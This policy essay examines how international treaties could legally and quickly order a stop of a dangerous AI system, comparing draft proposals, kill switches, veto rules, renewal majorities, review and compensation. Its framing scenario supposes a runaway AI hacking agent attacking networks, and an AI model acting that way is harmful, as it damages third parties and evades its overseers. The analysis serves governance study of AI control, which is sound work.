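The Director-General would have one emergency power. When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them.

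None of them would stop a system that is already running, and one could make it harder to correct. If the Director-General cut the limit on post-training, the further training of a finished model, to zero, the company could not lawfully retrain the system without an exemption from the technical body.

It is also unclear whether the United States or China could veto an urgent change during the thirty days. The general rule lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions, with no exception for urgent ones. If that rule applies, either country could end an urgent change before the thirty days are up, and a host with a seat on the Council could do so within minutes.

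The clause on urgent changes gives some support to the opposite view. It provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only in connection with the approval they need afterwards. A lawyer could argue that this specific rule overrides the general one. Scher and colleagues also describe these changes elsewhere as rapid but subject to slower review, which suggests that the Council would have to wait.

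In their commentary on the Council, however, they write more directly that the technical body can decide rapidly but that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". They therefore probably intended the veto to be immediate. The thirty-day power would still be useful against smaller states, or when the Council was merely slow, but not against a determined objection from the United States or China. One added sentence could settle the matter, for example by suspending the veto for the first seven days.

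### What the treaty allows if A refuses

B and C could start a formal dispute. A would have 36 hours to acknowledge their complaint and five days to explain itself, but only eight hours are available. The Council could also call for an inspection, and A would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But both Council members must agree to the inspection, and A must approve the inspectors.

If the Council found that A had violated the treaty, it could impose more monitoring, require A to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. But because the draft has no rule excluding a member from a decision about itself, the Council could never find the United States or China in violation without that country's consent. A could not, however, leave the treaty quickly, because it would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large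 chip clusters.

Protective Actions need no prior vote. If there is credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, any member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. That member must publish its reasons as soon as security permits, and stop once the threat is gone. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. A state still acts first and international review follows, but the threatened state acts instead of the host, so a host at fault cannot prevent the action.

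B and C could use this right only if the system were superintelligent or its developer had exceeded the training limits without permission, which the treaty treats as an attempt to build superintelligence. They could lawfully order an air strike against a superintelligence at hour 0, but they would have no quick remedy against an ordinary hacking agent.

Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and argue that being explicit about it strengthens deterrence. The threat may deter a small state that is secretly building a data centre. If A were the United States or China, B would be threatening to attack a nuclear power, which would probably retaliate even though the treaty forbids retaliation. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, but they leave this less violent option out of their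 draft.

### A joint project with kill switches

Another plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also includes kill switches. It proposes a single project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, which several countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

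The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The main text also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not.

Forethought's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and how to enforce the project's agreements. A stop order might fall under either, but the list does not mention one. The United States could order a stop as soon as its representative voted if that were an ordinary decision, but would need other members to agree if it were a major one. The plan has no emergency procedure and no deadline for a vote. Either way, the United States could block a stop order, because all the other members together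 have only 48 per cent of the vote.

The founders' consent matters more than it seems from the percentages. Non-founding members may buy up to 23 per cent of the project's shares, but companies that buy them get no votes. Forethought does not explain how to count shares without votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, just above two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, it could make major decisions alone, whereas under the main text it would still need five other founders to agree.

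The kill switches could make voting unnecessary. All the project's data centres would have them, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access, to guard against the United States seizing control. If one leader could use a switch alone, and B were a founder, B could stop the system at hour 0. But Forethought does not specify whether one leader is enough, what would justify using a switch, or who could turn the data centre back on. The draft treaty does not mention the switches.

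Each switch would presumably also halt everything else in the data centre, so false alarms would be expensive. Suppose nine leaders independently assess a safe system, each with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used earlier. If any one of them could act alone, they would stop the system needlessly 37 per cent of the time. Requiring two leaders to agree would reduce this to about 7 per cent. B and C could still act together if both were founders.

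The switches would also not affect systems outside the project. Members need the project's approval only for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold for the ban Scher and colleagues propose. The company in A might therefore have trained its hacking system lawfully and be running it in a private data centre that has no switch.

What happens after a refusal depends heavily on which country A is. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. If A were the United States, it could defeat any vote and send engineers to disconnect the switches on its own territory. If A were a smaller founder, the United States could outvote it on ordinary decisions, though someone would still have to carry out the order.

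Forethought's draft would exclude countries "not in good standing" from AI-related trade, and a country can lose good standing by launching a cyberattack on a member. But this test applies only to non-members, and the draft has no equivalent for a member that disobeys. It also does not settle whether an attack by a company's runaway system counts as an attack by A.

### A UN body with emergency powers

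Only one of the four arrangements expressly lets an international body shut down a running system. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty organisation linked to the UN. Its Executive Council could order the immediate shutdown of a high-risk AGI system, restrict access to computing power worldwide, or impose emergency patches. The Council's chair and at least two deputy chairs would have to approve the measure, and the full Council would review it within 48 hours.

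This is a pre-authorised emergency power, somewhat like the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency before a committee meets. If the three officials were on call and each took two hours on average to answer, the last answer would arrive after about 3 hours and 40 minutes on average, and there would be a 95 per cent chance of having all three within eight hours. A team of scientists on duty day and night would advise the officials.

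The same section of the proposal also lets two-thirds of the "available" Council members adopt emergency measures, which the full Council then reviews within seven days. Christoph does not explain whether this vote is an alternative to approval by the three officials or an additional requirement. If both were required, a stop would take longer and the host would have more chances to block it. If either were enough, opponents would have to win over both the chair and more than a third of the available members.

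The word "available" is also risky without a minimum number of members. If only three members could be reached at night, two of them could order a global restriction on computing power. A could fairly object, even if the evidence against its company was strong.

Christoph describes the two-thirds rule as a departure from "the usual consensus requirement", although an earlier section has the Council decide by qualified majority, without vetoes. The proposal also does not specify what would happen if the Council split during its review. A stop might continue until a majority lifted it, or lapse unless a majority renewed it. After 48 hours, which rule applied could decide whether the system came back on.

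No rule requires Council members to step aside when they have an interest in the case. The chair might come from A. The Council would include leaders from private companies, so an executive of the company that runs the system could vote on whether to stop it. Christoph's organisation could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The company might also deny that its system is AGI, which Christoph defines as a system that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of intellectual work, and argue that it is only very good at hacking. Christoph's technical thresholds would weaken that defence, because they include training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Leading models had passed that level long before 2026.

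The power to impose patches on a system calls for more caution than the power to stop it, for the same reasons that changing a system's objectives should require more signatures than halting it. At hour 0, halting the system is enough.

If A refused to comply, the organisation could turn to its enforcement rules, which allow it to suspend access to computing power, impose fines and restrict trade in AI hardware for a verified violation of the most serious kind. Christoph's examples of such violations include unauthorised AGI development and evading the monitors, but not disobeying a shutdown order. Fines and trade restrictions would not stop the system that night. Suspending the system's computing power would stop it, but A's government controls the data centre, and the proposal does not explain how anyone could cut off the machines without that government's help.

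For non-compliant states, Christoph relies on the UN Security Council's power to impose binding measures. The proposed organisation has no vetoes, but it would then depend on a council where five states hold one. A could block the measures if it or a friendly state were among those five.

States would also have to add the emergency powers to the treaty, because Christoph's outline of the treaty text mentions monitoring, inspections and penalties but not emergency shutdowns. Governments that ratified only what the outline contains could later deny that they had agreed to obey a shutdown order.

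### Treaties drafted in advance

All four arrangements leave gaps that governments would struggle to fill in eight hours. This strengthens the case for drafting treaties before a crisis, which Wilkinson and colleagues make in their Chatham House paper. Forethought gives similar reasons for writing in such detail, as do Scher and colleagues.

States can adopt an existing text quickly when they are frightened enough. After a chemical attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes against Syria. On 14 September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to apply it at once, without waiting the usual thirty days. The convention was twenty years old, and its inspection organisation was sixteen. Governments could hardly have negotiated the convention and set up the organisation in the 24 days after the attack.

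But 24 days is still far too long for B and C. A draft that nobody has signed gives them no authority over the data centre, so it can help only with the next incident. At least the emergency part has to be in force before hour 0. Governments could sign a short protocol on stop orders without first agreeing on who should build AGI or whether to ban superintelligence.

Such a protocol could combine parts of the proposals. Christoph's three officials could order a one-day stop, provided none came from A, B or C. Inspectors like those Scher and colleagues want in data centres could check the company's logs. If A refused, two of the other governments could use a kill switch like Forethought's to cut the system's outside connections. The protocol would have to cover systems in use as well as training runs, and state what happens if the later review ends in a tie.

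Country A could still reject the protocol, or sign it and later disconnect the switch. If A were the United States or China, whose companies run most of the systems that might need stopping, it would have the most reason to do so. A smaller host would find it harder to refuse because it depends on other countries for chips. The protocol might therefore work first in countries that do not host the most advanced systems.

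The table shows what each arrangement would allow in the incident as the proposals now stand.

| Arrangement | Who may act | Earliest lawful stop | Who can block it | If A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or host alone | The company, or A's government under its own laws | Within an hour, if the company is willing | The company and A's government together, by doing nothing | B and C can protect only their own networks and markets |
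| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The technical body for training runs; any member against superintelligence | Within hours for a training run; hour 0 against superintelligence; no clear power over other systems in use | The United States or China, except for Protective Actions | Inspection, sanctions and, against superintelligence, force |
| Joint project by Forethought | The United States, or a two-thirds majority if a stop is a major decision; possibly any founder's leader with a kill switch | Hour 0 by kill switch, if one leader is enough; no deadline for a vote | The United States in any vote; nobody is named for the switch | Kill switch for the project's own data centres; no stated penalty for members |
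| UN-linked body by Christoph | The chair and two deputy chairs, or two-thirds of available Council members | About four hours, with officials on call | The chair under one rule; more than a third of available members under the other | Limits on computing power and trade, then the Security Council, where A or an ally may have a veto |

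## Keeping emergency powers limited and accepted

Suppose A, B and C had signed a protocol on stop orders before hour 0. Three officials from other countries now order a one-day stop, and A's government objects that the evidence is weak. B and C can reply that A promised to obey such orders whether or not it found the evidence convincing.

A promise like this gives A what *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) calls a "content-independent" reason to comply. (This is the philosopher Allen Buchanan, not James Buchanan, the economist who wrote with Tullock.) People who join a club, for example, have a reason to follow its rules without first deciding whether each one is good. On this account, an institution has the right to rule if its officials are morally justified in making and enforcing rules and the people subject to those rules have content-independent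 moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. Self-interest is a weaker foundation because it can change quickly. A gained from the protocol when other countries' systems were the danger, but may lose from it when the danger comes from its own company.

Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, asks whether rational citizens would agree to emergency powers in advance, knowing that they might be among the victims. Voigt argues that frightened legislatures act quickly, and so doubts the usual argument that emergencies leave no time for ordinary procedures. The US Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, a counter-terrorism law of more than 300 pages, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. But the usual argument is much stronger when an emergency allows only eight hours to respond.

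Voigt argues that people overreact to rare catastrophes and that rules written in calm times can restrain them. Some evidence supports this. Countries without emergency rules in their constitutions declare emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. Among countries with such rules, those that make emergencies easier to declare have more of them, and their people's human rights suffer more after natural disasters. The countries compared differ in many other ways, but the findings support agreeing on emergency powers beforehand and keeping them narrow.

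### Where prior consent runs out

Governments can only consent to uses they can roughly foresee. When states joined the UN, they accepted that the Security Council could act against threats to peace, which most people took to mean particular conflicts. The Council's order of 28 September 2001 against terrorist financing imposed general laws on every country, with no end date. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) points out in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that much of the order came from a convention that only a minority of UN members had ratified. Officials with a power to stop AI systems that attack networks might similarly use it on a system that helps people organise protests. One test is whether the signatories would have agreed to that use if someone had described it to them when they signed. Governments will disagree about the answer, so the treaty needs a procedure for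 deciding.

Prior consent also leaves out people whose states never joined the treaty. A treaty binds only states that have accepted it, so an order to stop a system in a non-member country would lack that consent. Even an order within a member country can cut off foreign customers, as the American order of June 2026 did.

Buchanan and Keohane do not think the consent of states is enough, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. They consider worldwide democracy too demanding a standard. Their alternative requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would match, and broadly live up to its own rules and goals. It must give outsiders enough information to check its conduct and challenge its aims. Foreign customers who lost an AI service could therefore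 expect an explanation and a way to complain, even though their governments had no vote.

This standard fits AI awkwardly because it doesn't require China's consent for legitimacy, but a stop order against a Chinese company would need that consent in practice. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) argues that Buchanan and Keohane never show why the consent of democratic states is necessary, and that they mistake political disagreements for a lack of information. A and B could agree on every entry in the company's logs and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which a vote could settle but better information would not.

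Some members may have signed only because refusing was worse. After most trading nations agreed in 1994 to create the World Trade Organization, the United States and the European Community left the older trade agreement, so poor countries that rejected the new one would have lost guaranteed access to the two largest markets. A small state that signed an AI treaty to keep its supply of chips would be in a similar position. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even without free and fair agreement. The small state might therefore have a reason to obey if the authority prevented disasters, but it would have little reason if the powerful states that pressed it to sign exempted their own systems.

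### Sudden expansions of authority

In a crisis, international organisations sometimes take powers that nobody gave them. Kreuder-Sonnen calls this an "authority leap", as distinct from the slow, barely noticed growth of a bureaucracy. Officials or powerful governments act openly and justify their actions as necessary. They free themselves from other institutions' checks and weaken the legal protection of the people or states who must obey.

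Because international organisations have few means of coercion, they can exceed their powers only if their most powerful members support or at least tolerate it. An AI authority would therefore find it much easier to exceed its powers against a small host country than against the United States or China.

Kreuder-Sonnen expects many of these powers to become permanent, which he calls a ratchet effect. The states that gained from them can usually block their removal, especially where changing the rules takes a large majority or unanimity. Courts hesitate to overrule officials during a crisis, and each use sets a precedent for the next. But some powers shrink again. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, which summarises a later book, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on whether supporters or opponents of a power are more persuasive about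 whether it is proportionate. Supporters do best while the crisis still feels severe and the measures seem to work, and opponents when the measures violate rights that nearly everyone recognises.

### The Security Council's blacklists

The Council had been freezing the Taliban's money since 1999, and after September 2001 it added many people suspected of links with al-Qaida to its sanctions list. A government proposed a name to a committee of all fifteen Council members, and the name went on the list unless a member objected within a short period, at first 48 hours. Every country then had to freeze the person's assets. The suspects had no hearing, could not appeal to a court, and could get off the list only if the whole committee agreed. A Canadian judge compared their situation to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*.

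Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the UN list in October 2001. The EU applied the UN's decision through its own regulation, which Kadi could challenge in the EU's courts. He lost in the lower court in 2005, but on 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice struck down the regulation as it applied to him because it violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court did not rule on the UN list, and it gave the EU three months to correct the defects. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the allegations and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010, and in 2013 the Court of Justice confirmed the result because nobody had produced evidence for the allegations.

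Meanwhile the Council made concessions in stages. It created an office to receive requests for removal in 2006 and began publishing summaries of its reasons in 2008. In December 2009 it created an independent Ombudsperson, who interviews people on the list and reports to the committee. Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, that person comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the case to the full Council. The default now favours the suspect. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

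But the Council kept its power to make general laws. It used that power again in 2004, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and in 2014, against people travelling abroad to fight for groups such as Islamic State. Most permanent members wanted to keep both the lawmaking power and the blacklists, so Kreuder-Sonnen argues that their influence cannot explain why only the blacklists changed. The laws limited the sovereignty of states and were made while fear of terrorism was high. The main dispute over the blacklists took place between 2006 and 2012, after that fear had faded, and concerned individuals who had no way to defend themselves.

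Leverage may explain as much as persuasion does. The Council needed European authorities to freeze money in Europe, and a European court could stop them. Nobody had similar leverage over the general laws. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), Heupel adds that the Council made the 2004 law seem ordinary by working with established arms-control bodies and by asking states for the kind of reports they already submitted to UN human rights bodies and other international organisations. The Council also did not punish states that failed to comply, so they had little reason to protest.

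### The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

The EU's treaties gave the European Central Bank (ECB) the narrow task of keeping prices stable and forbade it to buy bonds directly from governments. Changing the treaties would have required every EU government to agree. By 2010 investors doubted that Greece and several other eurozone countries could repay their debts. In May 2010 the ECB began buying these countries' bonds from investors. Its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, defended the purchases as an exceptional response to exceptional circumstances.

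In July 2012 his successor, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to preserve the euro. That September the ECB announced a programme under which it could buy unlimited amounts of a government's bonds if the government accepted economic conditions. Micklitz (2020), in *The COVID-19 Threat*, notes that Draghi's statement calmed the markets and that the member states broadly followed his lead. The ECB never had to buy a bond under the programme.

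The bank also formed the "Troika" with the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund. The three negotiated the terms of rescue loans with Greece, Ireland and Portugal, and those terms extended to wages, health care and labour law. Greek voters rejected proposed terms in a referendum in July 2015, but their government accepted another loan a few weeks later. The loan agreement gave the lenders a potential veto over Greek economic legislation.

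Courts did little to limit these powers. In 2012 an Irish member of parliament, Thomas Pringle, challenged the eurozone's permanent rescue fund, and the Court of Justice approved it. In 2015 it also approved the ECB's unused bond programme. Germany's Constitutional Court was stricter about a later programme, ruling in May 2020 that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the economic side effects. The ECB then released documents setting out its reasoning, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued.

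Greece left its last loan programme in 2018, which ended the lenders' hold over its legislation, but the rescue fund still exists. When COVID-19 reached Europe, the ECB launched another large programme of bond purchases. Kreuder-Sonnen (2023), in *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?*, sees this as a continuation of the role the ECB had taken on in the euro crisis.

Koenig-Archibugi disputes that leaders escaped democratic control during the euro crisis. In early 2012 Germans opposed bailout payments to indebted EU countries by 61 to 28 per cent, and the German government's insistence on strict conditions followed their wishes closely. He argues that the real failure was that each government answered only to its own voters. Kreuder-Sonnen and the political scientist Jonathan White reply that matching opinion polls is no substitute for open debate, and that Greece was in effect under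 foreign emergency rule. Their reply seems right about Greece, whether or not it is right about Germany. Similarly, if voters in B and C approved of a stop order, that would not give voters in A a say over it.

Others defend such emergency action as a way around gridlock. The euro might have broken up before all the governments could amend the treaties, had the ECB waited for them. Kreuder-Sonnen accepts that emergency action can be legitimate if it is a last resort and achieves something important that less drastic measures could not. WHO's travel warnings during SARS probably met that test. But this argument justifies only a temporary power, and making it permanent requires some form of democratic approval. An AI authority might therefore be justified in exceeding its mandate to stop an attack, yet have no right to do the same a year later without that approval.

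*Constitutionalizing the EU in an age of emergencies* (2022) favors making the EU's ordinary executive simpler and more democratic over writing special rules for emergencies. States have no ordinary international executive for AI that they could reform in this way, so they would have to put the safeguards into the emergency power itself.

### Limits on who acts, how and for how long

The first safeguard is to separate the person who declares an emergency from the person who acts in it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), which proposes a way to control emergency detention after terrorist attacks, uses ancient Rome as an example. The Senate could ask the two consuls to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but a consul could not appoint himself, so he had no reason to exaggerate the danger. By Ackerman's account, Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none stayed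 longer than six months. The rule broke down in the first century BC, when Sulla and Julius Caesar used their armies to obtain the office on their own terms.

An AI protocol could let the five assessors declare the emergency and the three officials order the stop. This separation would be worthless if both groups served the same interests. For example, German chancellor Angela Merkel defended the Greek rescue by saying that the ECB, the Commission and the International Monetary Fund had determined there was an emergency, and those same three bodies then formed the Troika.

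Negotiators can also list the permitted measures, such as cutting outside connections, suspending computing power or holding a system in safe mode. The list should exclude changing the system's objectives, copying its weights and reading its customers' files. Officials may look for ways round such a list. The ECB, for example, could not buy bonds directly from governments, so it bought them from investors. Ackerman warns that "lawyers are cheap", and written limits work only when someone else must also agree to the action. The list may also lack a measure needed for a danger that nobody foresaw. Members could then vote to add one for that emergency only.

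An expiry clause puts the burden on those who want the power to continue. But if renewal is easy, the clause may achieve little. Israel's parliament can renew the state of emergency every year by a simple majority, and as of 2004 it had been in force since the state was founded. Poland's constitution has the opposite weakness. It allows an emergency of ninety days and a single extension of sixty, after which the emergency must end even if the danger continues. Ackerman thinks that such a rigid limit tempts leaders to break the law.

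### A stop order renewed three times

Ackerman proposes requiring a larger majority for each renewal. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. South Africa has a simpler version that stops at 60 per cent. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats there, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without any other party's help.

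Suppose a fifteen-member AI authority adopted this rule but used shorter periods, because keeping a system off is expensive. In the last column, each government is assumed to have an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a renewal.

| Decision | System stays off | Votes needed | No votes that block it | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stop, by the three officials | Day 1 | None | – | – |
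| First renewal | Days 2–8 | 8 | 8 | 99.6% |
| Second renewal | Days 9–15 | 9 | 7 | 98.2% |
| Third renewal | Days 16–22 | 11 | 5 | 83.6% |
| Fourth renewal | Days 23–29 | 12 | 4 | 64.8% |

If thirteen governments vote for the first renewal of the emergency stop, twelve for the second and eleven for the third, all three renewals pass. A fourth needs twelve votes, so if only the same eleven governments support it, the stop ends after 22 days.

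For detention, Ackerman would probably regard this as a success. Six months of detention damages a person's life much more than a week does. Politicians who have supported the emergency twice can oppose a third extension without looking weak. And a government that knows it will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use the power gently.

For an AI system the argument is weaker, because the system may be as dangerous on day 23 as it was on day 1. Using the earlier costs, a one-day stop is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 2 per cent. A needless seven-day renewal costs seven times as much, so renewing is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 12 per cent. That threshold is the same for every seven-day renewal, so the costs alone do not justify requiring a larger majority each time. The better reason is that governments get used to emergency powers and may start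 to use them for other purposes.

When a stop lapses, the AI system should restart in safe mode, without outside connections. Members that want a lasting ban could then propose one under the treaty's ordinary rules. Raising the required majority in steps also requires a fairly large membership. In a group of five, a simple majority and 60 per cent both mean three votes, while 70 and 80 per cent both mean four, so the number of votes needed would rise only once.

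### Reasons, review and compensation

When each renewal needs a larger majority than the last, those in charge have a motive to hide their mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, and give the committees immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each renewal, and a public report on the whole emergency would follow within a year of its end. In an AI authority, governments that voted against the stop could choose most of the members of such a committee.

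Publishing everything at once could show other attackers how the system broke in. The committee could release the reasons for the stop within days and the technical details after engineers had repaired the weakness. The Kadi case shows that reasons are not enough without evidence. If B refused to share intelligence with a committee on which A had influence, the authority should not renew the stop on B's secret evidence alone.

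Independent review is the safeguard that changed the blacklists, though it took eleven years to clear one man. Courts are also least willing to intervene during an emergency, when officials most need checking. Patberg, another contributor to the 2021 collection, doubts that the EU's Court of Justice would enforce an emergency constitution, because judges fear obstructing a rescue and lack the officials' expertise. A tribunal with its own engineers would depend less on the officials' account, and a deadline of, say, three days would limit delay. The tribunal should judge officials by what they could have known at the time, because otherwise they would hesitate to act in any uncertain case.

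Compensation should not depend on proof that anyone behaved badly. Ackerman wants the government to pay innocent detainees in full for their time in detention. Compensation that is not arranged in advance can take decades. The United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and Congress granted compensation to the survivors only in 1988. An AI fund could pay as soon as the tribunal found that the system had been safe. At £10 million a day, a needless stop of 22 days would cost £220 million, so the fund would need either large reserves or a cap on payments. Money would not restore customers who had moved to a competitor or help a patient whose hospital relied on the system.

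In *The Priority of Morality*, Cole (2004) objects to Ackerman's scheme because it is unjust for a government to lock up people it has no reason to suspect, no matter how large a majority approves or how much the detainees are paid. The objection has less force against switching off a machine, but it would apply if officials knew that doing so would endanger patients.

### What has to come before the stop

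If every safeguard had to operate first, the order would come too late. Suppose the five assessors are on duty and each takes an hour on average to reach a conclusion. The second call for a stop then comes after about 27 minutes. Approval by all three officials takes another 3 hours and 40 minutes by the earlier estimate, which brings the total to just over four hours. A judge who needed another four hours would use up the rest of the eight hours available.

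States should therefore settle the list of measures, the separation of roles and the length of the first stop when they write the treaty. In an emergency, two assessors should call for the stop, and the officials should sign a short record naming the system, the evidence, the measure and when it ends. The renewal votes, the full reasons, the tribunal and the compensation can come later.

An expiry clause can still bring the delay back. Suppose all fifteen governments favour renewal but each takes 24 hours on average to reply. There is about a 14 per cent chance that fewer than eight reply within the first day, in which case the system would restart even though no government wanted it to. A first stop of two days would reduce that chance to about 0.03 per cent. One day would be enough if governments had duty officers who could reply within a few hours.

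Review after a measure can adequately replace review beforehand only if someone can reverse the measure or remedy the harm. Most stop orders roughly meet this condition. A change to a system's objectives may be impossible to undo, so the full vote, the reasons and the tribunal's approval should all come first. If a system runs hospital equipment, the officials could cut its outside connections at once but wait to shut it down completely until its registered fallback has taken over.
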